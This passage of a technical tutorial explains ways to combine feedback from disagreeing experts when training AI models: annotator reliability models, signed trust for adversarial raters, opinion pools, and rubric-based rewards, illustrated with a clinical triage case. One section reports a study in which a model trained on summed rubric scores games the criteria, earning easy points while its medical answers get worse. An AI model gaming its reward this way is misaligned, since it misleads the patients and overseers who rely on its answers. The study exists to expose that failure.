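and gives "emergency" a probability of 0.6%. A warning from Adams multiplies the odds of an emergency by 20, but one from Clark multiplies them by only 3.4. Two votes for "emergency" therefore count for more when they come from Adams and Brown than when one of them is Clark's. When the method re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, Clark's false-alarm rate rises from 28.1% to 29.5%. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

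### What the method assumes

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two assumptions: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and annotators' errors are independent given the right answer. Experts who trained together break the second assumption. If Adams and Brown learned the same mistake, the method counts their shared error as two independent confirmations and records a mistake for Clark each time she gets such a case right.

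The method ignores that some cases are harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A later model called GLAD accounts for difficulty by giving each annotator an ability $\alpha$ and each case an ease $\beta$, and setting the chance of a right answer to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. A mistake on a hard case is therefore weaker evidence of low ability under GLAD than a mistake on an easy one.

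With $K$ possible answers, each expert's confusion matrix has $K(K-1)$ numbers to estimate. On the four-step urgency scale that Linzmayer and colleagues used, that is 12 per clinician and 60 for a panel of five. A panel that reviews a few hundred messages will produce hardly any examples of the rarer mistakes. The method also ignores the order of the scale, so it estimates the chance of confusing neighbouring levels separately from the chance of confusing the two extremes.

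*BayesPath* (2026), which applies the method to an AI system that reads pathology slides, notes that votes alone cannot distinguish one set of error rates from the set obtained by swapping the answers. Even unlimited data would not resolve this. The table of 100 messages would fit equally well if all three clinicians were nearly always wrong and the messages marked as emergencies could really wait. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from this solution. *BayesPath* uses its own initial estimate for each slide, both as the starting point and as a prior, to tie the error rates to the right answers.

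### Comparisons with signed trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to comparisons in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains one reward model $R$ for the whole panel and learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$. The chance that expert $k$ prefers output $y$ to output $z$ is

$$P_k(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(y) - R(z))\big)$$

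which is the Bradley–Terry model when every trust value is 1. If $y$'s reward is 2 points higher than $z$'s, an expert with a trust of 1 prefers $y$ with a probability of 88%. With a trust of 0 the probability is 50%, and with a trust of −1 it is 12%.

Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. Write $\Delta R$ for the reward gap, and let $v$ be 1 if the expert prefers $y$ and 0 if she prefers $z$. The derivative of the loss on one comparison with respect to her trust value is

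$$\big(\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - v\big)\,\Delta R$$

and training moves $\alpha_k$ in the opposite direction. Suppose the gap is 1 and her trust value is 0. The derivative is −0.5 if she agrees with the reward model, which raises her trust, and +0.5 if she disagrees, which lowers it. An expert who answers at random has an average derivative of zero at this point. If her trust were 1, the average would be $0.73 - 0.5 = 0.23$, which pushes it back towards zero. An expert who consistently disagrees ends up below zero, and the reward model then learns the opposite of what she says.

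If the rewards were fixed and every gap were 1, an expert who agrees with the reward model on a share $q$ of comparisons would end up with a trust of $\log(q/(1-q))$. This is the log-odds weight from the start of the section, but with accuracy replaced by agreement with the reward model. An expert who agrees 90% of the time gets a trust of 2.20 whether or not the reward model is right.

To keep training stable, Hosseini and colleagues rescale the trust values so that the largest has a magnitude of 1. They also weight the reward loss so that an expert's influence on the rewards is roughly proportional to the square of her trust value. An expert with half the trust value of the leading expert therefore has about a quarter of the influence.

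The formula also has an ambiguity like the one in Dawid–Skene. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether three experts are right and one has everything backwards, or one is right and three have everything backwards. If training settles on the wrong signs, the updated model will learn to do what the reliable experts advised against.

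TriTrust-PBRL starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert, so its first step follows whichever side has more experts. The trust values then separate according to whether each expert agrees with the direction of that step. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a majority rule and say that it doesn't guarantee correctness.

### Experiments with simulated experts

The experiments used simulated experts instead of humans. The researchers chose a true reward and used software to generate answers from it. "Reliable" experts tended to prefer the output with the higher true reward, "adversarial" experts tended to prefer the one with the lower true reward, and "noisy" experts answered at random.

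In the first set of tests, the reward model only had to recover the true reward. Over 200 runs for each panel, it found the right direction this often:

| Panel of four | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable experts and one adversarial one, the method that started from zero gave the reliable experts an average trust value of about 0.84 and the adversarial one about −0.84. The researchers also tested every possible mix of the three types of expert in a panel of ten. The method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, did no better than chance when their numbers were equal, and learned the reverse of the true reward when adversarial experts were in the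 majority.

The second set of tests used simulated robots. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. PEBBLE, the system TriTrust-PBRL builds on, gives every expert equal weight, and its success rate stayed near zero. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 points, and the other comparison-based methods scored at most 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth expert was noisy instead of adversarial.

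An adversarial expert was sometimes more useful than a noisy one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons from two reliable and three noisy experts, the final score was 263. Replacing one noisy expert with an adversarial one raised it to 533. The effect appeared in three of four such pairs of panels, with only five runs per panel, and disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. On the panel with the adversarial expert, a version of Dawid–Skene in the same system scored about 850, and TriTrust-PBRL scored about 950.

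These results show that the method can identify a simulated expert whose preferences are exactly backwards and reverse those preferences. RIME is a weak baseline here because, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, its designers meant it to handle individual bad comparisons, not an expert who is always backwards. The researchers prove that the data determine the rewards and trust values up to scale and sign, but the proof requires experts to judge some of the same pairs, and in the robot tests each expert judged different pairs.

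Real specialists are unlikely to disagree with their colleagues on everything, so the most realistic tests were those with an expert who reversed her preferences only 25% or 50% of the time. The method still found the right direction in every run, and her trust value was near zero or slightly positive. A clinician who shares the panel's preferences on most messages but opposes them on one kind of message would probably get a similar value. But none of the simulated experts had a different, equally defensible reward in mind, so the experiments can't show how much the updated model loses when such an expert is discounted.

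Hosseini and colleagues describe three recent methods that also weight feedback by reliability, in this case for training language models. RAPL (2025) estimates the reliability of each judgment and weights it accordingly when training the reward model. RE-PO (2026) alternates, as Dawid–Skene does, between estimating how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct. RGPO (2026) estimates annotators' reliability together with their underlying consensus, and makes larger updates where reliable annotators agree. Like Dawid–Skene, a method of this kind that uses only the annotators' preferences has difficulty telling a mistake from a minority view.

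### When dissent looks like error

Suppose that in the table of 100 messages, Adams and Brown are family doctors and Clark is an emergency physician. For each message, all three estimate the same risk of a serious condition. Adams and Brown send a patient to the emergency department when the risk is above 10%, and Clark does so when it is above 3%. The 18 messages that only Clark marked are those with a risk between 3% and 10%, and the other disagreements are careless mistakes.

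The table is the same as before, so Dawid–Skene still gives Clark a false-alarm rate of 28% and the 18 messages a 0.6% probability of being emergencies. Nobody on the panel thinks the risk is that low. The figure is an estimate of how likely the messages are to count as emergencies by Adams and Brown's standard. If the panel had two emergency physicians and one family doctor, the method would instead estimate that the family doctor often misses emergencies.

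Clark's confusion matrix suggests that she applies a different standard rather than making careless mistakes, although the table alone can't prove this. She differs from the majority on 20 messages and chose the more urgent answer on 18 of them, while Adams's five differences split three to two. Careless mistakes are more likely to go in both directions. A practitioner who sees a one-sided pattern should ask the expert about it before reducing her weight, although a firm misconception could produce the same pattern.

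Judging users' reliability by their agreement with the deployed model they are correcting creates a further problem. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) consider business teams who correct a document classifier. Each document goes to only one user, so users' answers can't be compared with each other. The researchers define a user's trust score as the share of their labels that match the classifier's, and leave out feedback from users with low scores when they retrain the classifier.

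Lockhart and colleagues tested filtering out unreliable users on newsgroup posts and news articles. Their simulated users always gave the right label, answered at random or consistently confused some categories. The classifier accepted everyone's feedback for the first three rounds, because this improved the results, and then dropped users with scores below 0.3. They report that the filtering improved the classifier.

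The score makes sense if the classifier is mostly right and users see a random mix of documents, as in these simulations. But suppose a specialist always gives the right label and handles only documents that the classifier gets wrong 80% of the time. Her score is 0.2, so the practitioner discards her feedback, though the classifier needs her corrections most. A second version of the filter keeps only users with above-average scores. If the calf model had learned the majority's answers, Adams and Brown would each match it on 95 of the 100 messages and Clark on 80, so this version would drop Clark and the next model would learn only from Adams and Brown.

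*SURF* (2020) also deals with users' feedback on a deployed classifier, but it treats the classifier as one more user in the Dawid–Skene model. It estimates error rates for both the classifier and the users, so it no longer defines a user's reliability as agreement with the classifier. It still favours the standard that most users apply.

### A separate weight for each topic

An expert can also be reliable on one topic and unreliable on another. If a clinician is right 90% of the time about blood clots and 60% of the time about rashes, and sees equal numbers of each, her overall accuracy is 75%. A weight based on that overall accuracy would be 1.10, which is half what she should have on clots and nearly three times what she should have on rashes.

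Estimating separate weights for each topic takes more data, because with six topics the five clinicians' confusion matrices would contain 360 numbers instead of 60. Topic weights can also worsen the problem with dissent. Clark agrees with the majority on 80 of the 100 messages, so a single weight based on agreement would be 1.39. Suppose all 18 of her lone warnings are among 25 messages about swelling in one leg. On that topic she agrees with the majority only 28% of the time, and her weight is −0.94. The practitioner would then count Clark's advice to go to the emergency department as evidence that the patient can wait, on the topic where an emergency physician may have the most to contribute.

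Hosseini and colleagues describe an approach that avoids this reversal. Czempin and colleagues (2025) let an annotator's expertise vary with context but not fall below zero. They also use a trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the reward model to keep. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested methods that account for expertise, but they specified the simulated teachers' expertise in advance and left estimating it for later.

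Topic weights may bring little benefit even when the right answers are available for training. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) combined three "experts", each the same language model with a different prompt, to answer multiple-choice questions about medicine, physics and computer science. They trained a model on questions with known answers to estimate each expert's credibility from the text of the question. A weighted average using these estimates was right 66.54% of the time, the same as one with fixed weights. Another method that took the question into account gave the best-calibrated probabilities but was right 64.83% of the time.

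Tenali and colleagues conclude that using the context improves performance, but accuracy varied by several points between their three trials, so the test can't establish a small gain. Three prompts for one model also probably differ less than a cardiologist and a dermatologist. Always using the prompt that matched the subject gave 67.16% accuracy, so even choosing perfectly between prompts by subject would have improved on the fixed weights by less than a point.

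### Known outcomes and calibration questions

If the practitioner can find out what happened to the patients, she can measure experts' accuracy without relying on the majority. Liu and Etesami use this kind of evidence for panels of language models. A person or an automatic check scores every answer, and their method adjusts each model's voting power as the scores come in. A similar method on a medical panel would give more weight to an expert who repeatedly dissents and turns out to be right.

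Scoring by outcomes can still penalise Clark for her lower threshold. Suppose follow-up finds that one of the 18 patients whom only Clark would have sent to the emergency department had a clot, which is about what all three clinicians expected. If the practitioner marks each answer as right or wrong, Clark was wrong 17 times and right once, so her weight falls. But this score treats a needless visit and a missed clot as equally bad. If a missed clot is more than 17 times as bad as a needless visit, Clark gave better advice on these messages than Adams and Brown.

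The practitioner can avoid some of this difficulty by asking experts to estimate the risk and leaving the threshold for action to a separate decision. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from risk analysis, weights experts by how well they make such estimates. Each expert first answers *calibration questions*, whose answers the practitioner knows but the expert does not, such as how many of the last 1,000 patients with one swollen leg at a clinic had a clot. For each question, she gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she expects the truth to fall below them 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. If she is well calibrated, the truth should lie outside her low-to-high range on about two of 20 questions.

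Cooke's method gives each expert one score for calibration, which is how closely her answers match these frequencies, and another for how narrow her ranges are. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Clark would do as well as her colleagues on such a test, because she estimates the same risks and disagrees with them only about when to act.

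Calibration questions have to resemble the cases that the experts will judge. A short test gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. If a clinician gets 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions right, the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from 58% to 92%, which corresponds to a log-odds weight between 0.3 and 2.4. With this much uncertainty, it would be unwise to exclude a colleague who got 14 right. Some questions, such as whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, have no known answer to test against.

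A practitioner can also combine a few known answers with Dawid–Skene. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments and set the starting estimates of the models' error rates from 400 human-labelled examples. But if the known answers affect only the starting estimates, the unlabelled cases can pull later estimates away from those answers. Keeping the known answers fixed in every round would prevent this on the labelled cases. If a senior colleague wrote the known answers, a junior expert's score measures agreement with that colleague.

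### Learning from experts where they are consistent

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, proposes using agreement among experts to choose what a model learns from in each case, rather than to decide which experts to trust. The model would learn from the experts' decisions in cases where they are consistent with one another, and from observed outcomes in the rest. Learning from experts can help because recorded outcomes often capture only part of what matters in a decision. For example, a scan can rule out a clot in a patient with a swollen leg, but the patient may have a serious infection that a record of clots would miss.

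In many organisations only one expert sees each case, so nobody can directly check whether experts agree on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate consistency with *influence functions*, which approximate how a model's predictions would change if a training example counted slightly more or less. The practitioner trains a model to predict experts' decisions, then checks whose past decisions support its prediction for a new case. If many experts' decisions push the prediction the same way, the experts are probably consistent on cases of that kind. If the prediction depends on one or two experts, there is less reason to think their colleagues would agree.

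In the journal version's tests on simulated clinical data and real child welfare data, combining experts' decisions with observed outcomes gave better predictions than learning from either alone.

The method helps Clark because disagreeing on one kind of message doesn't reduce her influence on the others. To apply the same idea to the 100 messages, the practitioner would use the clinicians' answers for the 70 on which they all agree and look up what happened to the patients in the other 30. But experts who agree may still share a bias.

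The outcomes may also be incomplete. If the panel tells most patients with mild symptoms to rest at home, few of them will have a scan, and the records will miss some clots. Treating the missing scans as negative results will make staying at home look safer than it is.

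## Combining rules, probabilities and written criteria with labels

Votes, reward models and reliability weights all require the experts to answer the same question in the same form, but panels often don't. On the calf message, one clinician might choose a label ("emergency department now") and another might state a rule ("swelling in only one leg is always urgent"). A third might put the chance of a clot at 5%, and a fourth might comment that the reply should have included a question about breathlessness. The practitioner has to translate these into a common form before she can combine them, and to do so she has to decide some questions that the experts never answered.

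### Feedback as evidence about a reward

One approach treats every item of feedback as evidence about a hidden reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assume that a person who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options and tends to choose those with a higher reward. The practitioner specifies the set of options, $\mathcal{C}$, and a *grounding function*, $\psi$, which maps each option to the behaviour it implies. The probability that the person chooses option $c^*$ is then

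$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a comparison of two outputs with $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To combine several items, the practitioner multiplies their probabilities, giving each item its own $\beta$, and looks for the reward that best explains all of them.

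For example, suppose the practitioner considers only two possible rewards for the three replies and thinks them equally likely at the start:

| | A: emergency department now | B: doctor within 48 hours | C: rest at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparing reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One clinician compares replies A and B and prefers A. This choice is 73% probable under the cautious reward and 12% probable under the sparing one, so the odds are now 6.1 to 1 in favour of the cautious reward. Another clinician rewrites a draft, reply C, as B. If she could only keep C or change it to B, the rewrite is equally probable under both rewards and the odds stay at 6.1 to 1. But if she could have written any of the three replies, she also passed over A, and the odds fall to 2.3 to 1. If the practitioner also gives the rewrite a $\beta$ of 2, because she thinks people take more care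 over rewriting than comparing, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1 and the sparing reward becomes more probable.

The clinicians' feedback is the same in all three calculations. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a set of options is risky, because nobody observes the options and the practitioner may get them wrong.

Rules need a grounding function too. "Don't tell her to rest at home" is consistent with both A and B, but a clinician who wanted A would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues' method can make this inference because it accounts for what else the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the form of the feedback is informative, since someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it. Drawing conclusions from the form is less safe on a panel, as a clinician may have written a rule only because she had no time to label cases.

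Jeon and colleagues wrote the formula for combining items of feedback from one person, and it assumes that the items are independent once the reward is known. Applying it to a panel also assumes, as an ordinary reward model does, that all the experts share one reward. Jeon and colleagues say that how to aggregate several people's preferences ethically is an open problem.

Using more forms of feedback doesn't always help, even when there is only one reward to learn. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six forms of feedback for ten tasks, most of which involved robot movement or driving. The forms were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a reward model on each form and averaged the six models' outputs.

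The average did as well as the best single form on one running task, but no better than a typical single form on a walking task. Preliminary tests suggested that using a selection of forms works better than using all six. All the simulated feedback for a task came from the same true reward, so the experiment can't show what happens when experts who use different forms also have different standards.

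### Rules as noisy labellers

*Weak supervision* uses experts' rules to label cases that no expert has seen. The practitioner writes each rule as a short function that labels the cases it covers and abstains on the rest. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an expert says that everyone under 18 should have a negative label. If several experts state rules, each function's label counts as a vote on the case. The practitioner can take the majority label, or estimate each function's accuracy from its agreement with the others, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for people, and train the model on the resulting probabilities. A clinician's hand labels can be included as another set of votes, with abstentions on most cases.

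The practitioner decides which cases a rule covers. The patient wrote that her left calf was sore and swollen, so a function that looks for the words "one leg" would miss her message. A broader function might also catch sprained ankles, which the physician may not have had in mind. The practitioner can check by showing the physician a sample of the messages her rule labels and asking which ones she would label differently.

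Rules can also give their authors a lot of influence. If a rule covers 400 messages and a colleague has labelled 20 of them differently by hand, the rule alone determines the labels of the other 380. An expert who states the same idea twice may get two votes. Suppose each rule is right 80% of the time. One physician's rules about "swelling in one leg" and "one calf larger than the other" both vote for the emergency department, and a family doctor's rule votes for a visit. If the practitioner treats the three rules as independent, the odds are $4 \times 4 / 4 = 4$ to 1 in favour of the emergency department. If the physician's two rules always fire together, they are one judgment, and the odds are even.

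### Requirements as penalties

A practitioner can also add a requirement to the loss as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret, but converting it into votes makes it clearer.

Suppose two of five clinicians label messages about one swollen leg as emergencies, so the share for "emergency" is $s = 0.4$. The practitioner adds the penalty $\lambda(1 - p)$ to enforce one physician's rule that all such messages are emergencies, where $p$ is the model's probability of "emergency". The loss on each message is

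$$-s \log p - (1 - s)\log(1 - p) + \lambda(1 - p)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $p - s = \lambda\, p(1 - p)$. The last column shows how many extra votes for "emergency" would have had the same effect as the penalty:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of "emergency" after training | Equivalent extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 22 |

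A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the rule about as much influence as three clinicians added to a panel of five. If the code adds up the losses on the five labels instead of averaging them, $\lambda$ has to be five times as large to have the same effect. The practitioner could therefore ask the panel how many votes the rule should be worth and work out $\lambda$ from the answer.

### Pooling probabilities

When experts give probabilities, the practitioner can combine them with an *opinion pool*. The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities, and the *logarithmic pool* is a weighted average of the log-odds:

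$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1 - p_{\text{log}}} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1. Suppose three clinicians with equal weights put the chance that a patient has a certain infection at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The linear pool gives

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.01}{3} \approx 0.60$$

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the clinicians' odds, which are 9, 9 and 1/99. This is the same as taking the cube root of their product, so the pooled odds are about 0.94 and the probability is $0.94/1.94 \approx 0.48$. If the practitioner converts the pooled probability to a yes-or-no label using a threshold of one half, the choice of pool determines whether the model learns that this patient has the infection.

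The pools differ because the logarithmic one gives much more influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If the third clinician lowers her estimate from 0.01 to 0.0001, the linear pool hardly moves, but the logarithmic pool falls from 0.48 to 0.17. If she says zero, the logarithmic pool falls to zero whatever the others think. That may be right if she has seen a test result that rules the infection out, but it also gives her a veto when she is merely overconfident.

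This also makes it risky to mix labels with probabilities. If the practitioner records a clinician's "no" as a probability of zero, that clinician can overrule everyone who gave an estimate. The practitioner has to decide what probability a "no" stands for, perhaps by checking how often such answers have been right.

The logarithmic pool handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. Suppose a blood test triples the odds of infection. The logarithmic pool gives a probability of 0.74 whether the clinicians update their estimates before pooling or the practitioner updates the pooled estimate afterwards. The linear pool gives 0.65 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

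Neither pool treats the clinicians as independent sources of evidence. If all three say 0.9, both pools give 0.9. But if the prior probability of infection was 0.5 and each clinician had seen a different, independent test, the combined odds of infection would be $9^3 = 729$ to 1.

A practitioner can also choose a pool without noticing. If she adds each clinician's probability to the dataset as a separate soft label and trains with cross-entropy, the loss is smallest when the model predicts the average of those probabilities, which is the linear pool.

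### When majority votes contradict each other

Experts can also describe how facts are connected. A *Bayesian network* represents these connections as a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. Richardson and Domingos (2003) made an early attempt to build one from a panel of experts in *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*. They noted that researchers had traditionally assumed a single, self-consistent source of knowledge. Their method learned the network's structure from several experts, then used data to refine the structure and estimate the probabilities. They found that even a few experts who make mistakes can provide good knowledge when their input is combined.

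Combining such statements one at a time can produce an impossible result. For example, the arrows in a Bayesian network must not form a loop. Suppose one expert draws X→Y→Z, another draws Y→Z→X and a third draws Z→X→Y. The arrows X→Y, Y→Z and Z→X each appear in two of the three diagrams, so a majority vote on each arrow keeps all three and creates a loop that no expert drew.

The same thing can happen with a treatment decision. Suppose a clinic starts blood thinners before a scan only if a clot is likely and the patient's risk of bleeding is low. Three clinicians accept this policy and vote on one patient:

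| | Is a clot likely? | Is the bleeding risk low? | Start treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clinician 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Clinician 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each clinician is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the treatment that follows from them. A model trained on the majority label in each column would learn labels that contradict the clinic's policy. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any rule will produce such contradictions on some panels if it treats all experts equally and decides every statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement.

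The practitioner can avoid the contradiction by having the experts vote only on the conditions and deriving the treatment from the result, or by having them vote only on the treatment. This patient would be treated only under the first method.

Their accuracy depends on the patient. If each clinician independently judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, the panel reaches the right treatment decision this often:

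| True state of the patient | Vote on the conditions | Vote on the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 48% |
| Only one condition holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither condition holds | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conditions leads to treatment for more of the patients who need it than voting on the treatment does, but also for more of those who don't. The better choice depends on whether missed or unnecessary treatment is worse, and on how common each kind of patient is.

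Voting on the conditions also gives the model reasons it can show to users. But it can commit the panel to a treatment that most of its members oppose, as it does here, and it depends on every clinician accepting the policy. If clinician 2 also objects to treating anyone before a scan, votes on the two conditions won't reveal this.

### How far experts agree on written criteria

Developers increasingly ask experts to write criteria for a good answer, then use a language model to judge each response against them. A prominent example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of answers to health questions. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and many apply to only one conversation. HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply more widely and have the backing of several physicians.

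OpenAI measured agreement by having 186 physicians judge whether responses met the consensus criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing a response with a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", they would agree by chance about 65% of the time. Correcting for this, as Cohen's kappa does, gives a value of about 0.36. Physicians who agree that a criterion matters may therefore still disagree about whether a response meets it.

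Wording the criteria better may not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so most disagreements were ties that a majority vote could not settle.

Experts may also accept each other's criteria without wanting the same answers. In *PRBench* (2025), finance and law experts wrote and weighted criteria, and an independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". Agreement was 93.9%, but accepting a reasonable criterion on a colleague's list is easier than writing the same list.

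*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test. For each of 823 clinical cases, two clinicians independently wrote lists of weighted criteria for a good medical note. The researchers kept a list only if it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. A language model then used each list to rank ten AI-written notes on the case.

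In seven rounds with different versions of the note-writing system, the median rank correlation between the two clinicians' lists was between 0.38 and 0.57. Ignoring ties, the two lists therefore put a given pair of notes in the same order about 69% to 79% of the time. Agreement was lower for the later versions, probably because most of their notes were good and hard to rank. The company that makes the system funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

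### Turning criteria into a reward

The usual reward in training is the points a response earns divided by the positive points available. This works badly if the experts' criteria contradict each other. Suppose an emergency physician gives 8 points for telling the patient to go to the emergency department now, and a family doctor gives 7 for telling her to see a doctor within 48 hours. The panel also gives 3 points for asking about breathlessness and 2 for explaining how to rest the leg.

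A reply that recommends the emergency department and meets both minor criteria scores $13/20 = 0.65$, and one that recommends a visit scores 0.60. But a reply that tells the patient to go to the emergency department now or see a doctor within 48 hours could score 1.0, because the judge checks each criterion separately. Training would then favour a reply that leaves her to choose between the two recommendations.

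Negative criteria can prevent this. If the physician also deducts 8 points for advice to wait up to 48 hours, and the family doctor deducts 7 for advice to go to the emergency department, the hedged reply scores 0.25 and recommending a visit scores 0.20. Recommending the emergency department now scores highest, at 0.30, because of the physician's one-point advantage.

Whoever sets the points therefore has a lot of influence, and that isn't always the experts. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians edited criteria that a language model had drafted, but they could not change the points in the editing tool. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking it for one overall score. Nobody then has to set weights by hand, but the practitioner can no longer calculate how much each expert's criteria counted.

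Adding up points can cause harm even when the criteria don't directly contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model using a weighted sum of scores on medical criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria of the kind it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

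This is probably because a model can make up for missing the most important advice by earning easier points elsewhere. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3. Similarly, a long list of minor criteria from one expert on a panel could offset another expert's single warning.

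The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that a group earned points only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also lets a serious failure cancel a group's points, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Another language model did the scoring, so clinicians might judge the size of the changes differently. But two judges shown the answers without any criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in about 66% and 94% of pairs.

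*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives a response no reward if it clearly fails any criterion marked as essential. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for how criteria depend on one another. Such a method could, for example, withhold credit for the right dose if the response recommends the wrong drug.

These rules protect an important criterion from being outweighed, but they work only if the experts' criteria are compatible. If the emergency physician and the family doctor both mark their advice as essential, any reply that clearly recommends one course of action scores zero. The model then learns nothing from these messages about which advice to give, unless the judge accepts a hedged reply.

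### Comments and conflicting criteria

A practitioner can also derive criteria from experts' comments. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft criteria that would explain experts' comments on documents. The model then used the criteria to predict the comments on each passage, compared its predictions with the real comments, and revised the criteria that had led to wrong predictions.

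The predictions scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 across nine tasks without criteria and 4.93 with the final criteria. The same language model wrote and scored the predictions. Only two of the nine tasks used comments that people made in real reviews. On those, the scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71, and the smaller gain was within the variation between runs. If two experts comment on the same passage, the method treats their comments as separate examples and doesn't reconcile them.

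Little research on written criteria deals with experts who contradict each other. *CriterAlign* (2026), which concerns judging computer code, includes a check that could help. A language model compares each new criterion with those already accepted and flags it if it means the opposite of one of them. The model is told not to flag differences of degree, such as a limit of 120 words and one of 150, so on a medical panel it could miss a dispute about whether a patient should see a doctor within 24 hours or 48. A practitioner who drops every flagged criterion also favours the expert who submitted criteria first.

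Rewording criteria until AI judges agree on them does not replace asking the experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording made AI judges agree more with one another but did not bring them closer to human judgments.

Asking the two clinicians which patients each criterion is for may be more useful. The emergency physician may be thinking of patients who are breathless or have had recent surgery, and the family doctor of patients with neither. If so, adding those conditions removes the conflict, and the practitioner can use both criteria without weighing one against the other. If the clinicians still disagree about the woman with the sore calf, the practitioner at least knows which patients the dispute concerns.

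## Combining per-expert gradients or separately trained models

A practitioner can start training without first reconciling the experts' feedback. She can compute a separate loss from each expert's feedback and combine the *gradients*, which show how to change the parameters to reduce each loss. Or she can train a separate copy of the model for each expert and combine the copies' parameters. Either way, one expert can give labels and another comparisons, because each expert's feedback has its own loss. The practitioner still has to deal with the conflict between the experts when she chooses a single change to the parameters.

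### Gradients that conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The loss falls fastest in the direction of the negative gradient, called the *descent direction*. When the parameters move in some other direction, an expert's loss falls at a rate given by the *inner product* of that direction and her descent direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

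Suppose a model has two parameters. A family doctor's descent direction is $a = (4, 0)$ and an emergency physician's is $b = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $4 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = -4$. Because it is negative, a step in either clinician's direction increases the other's loss. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative.

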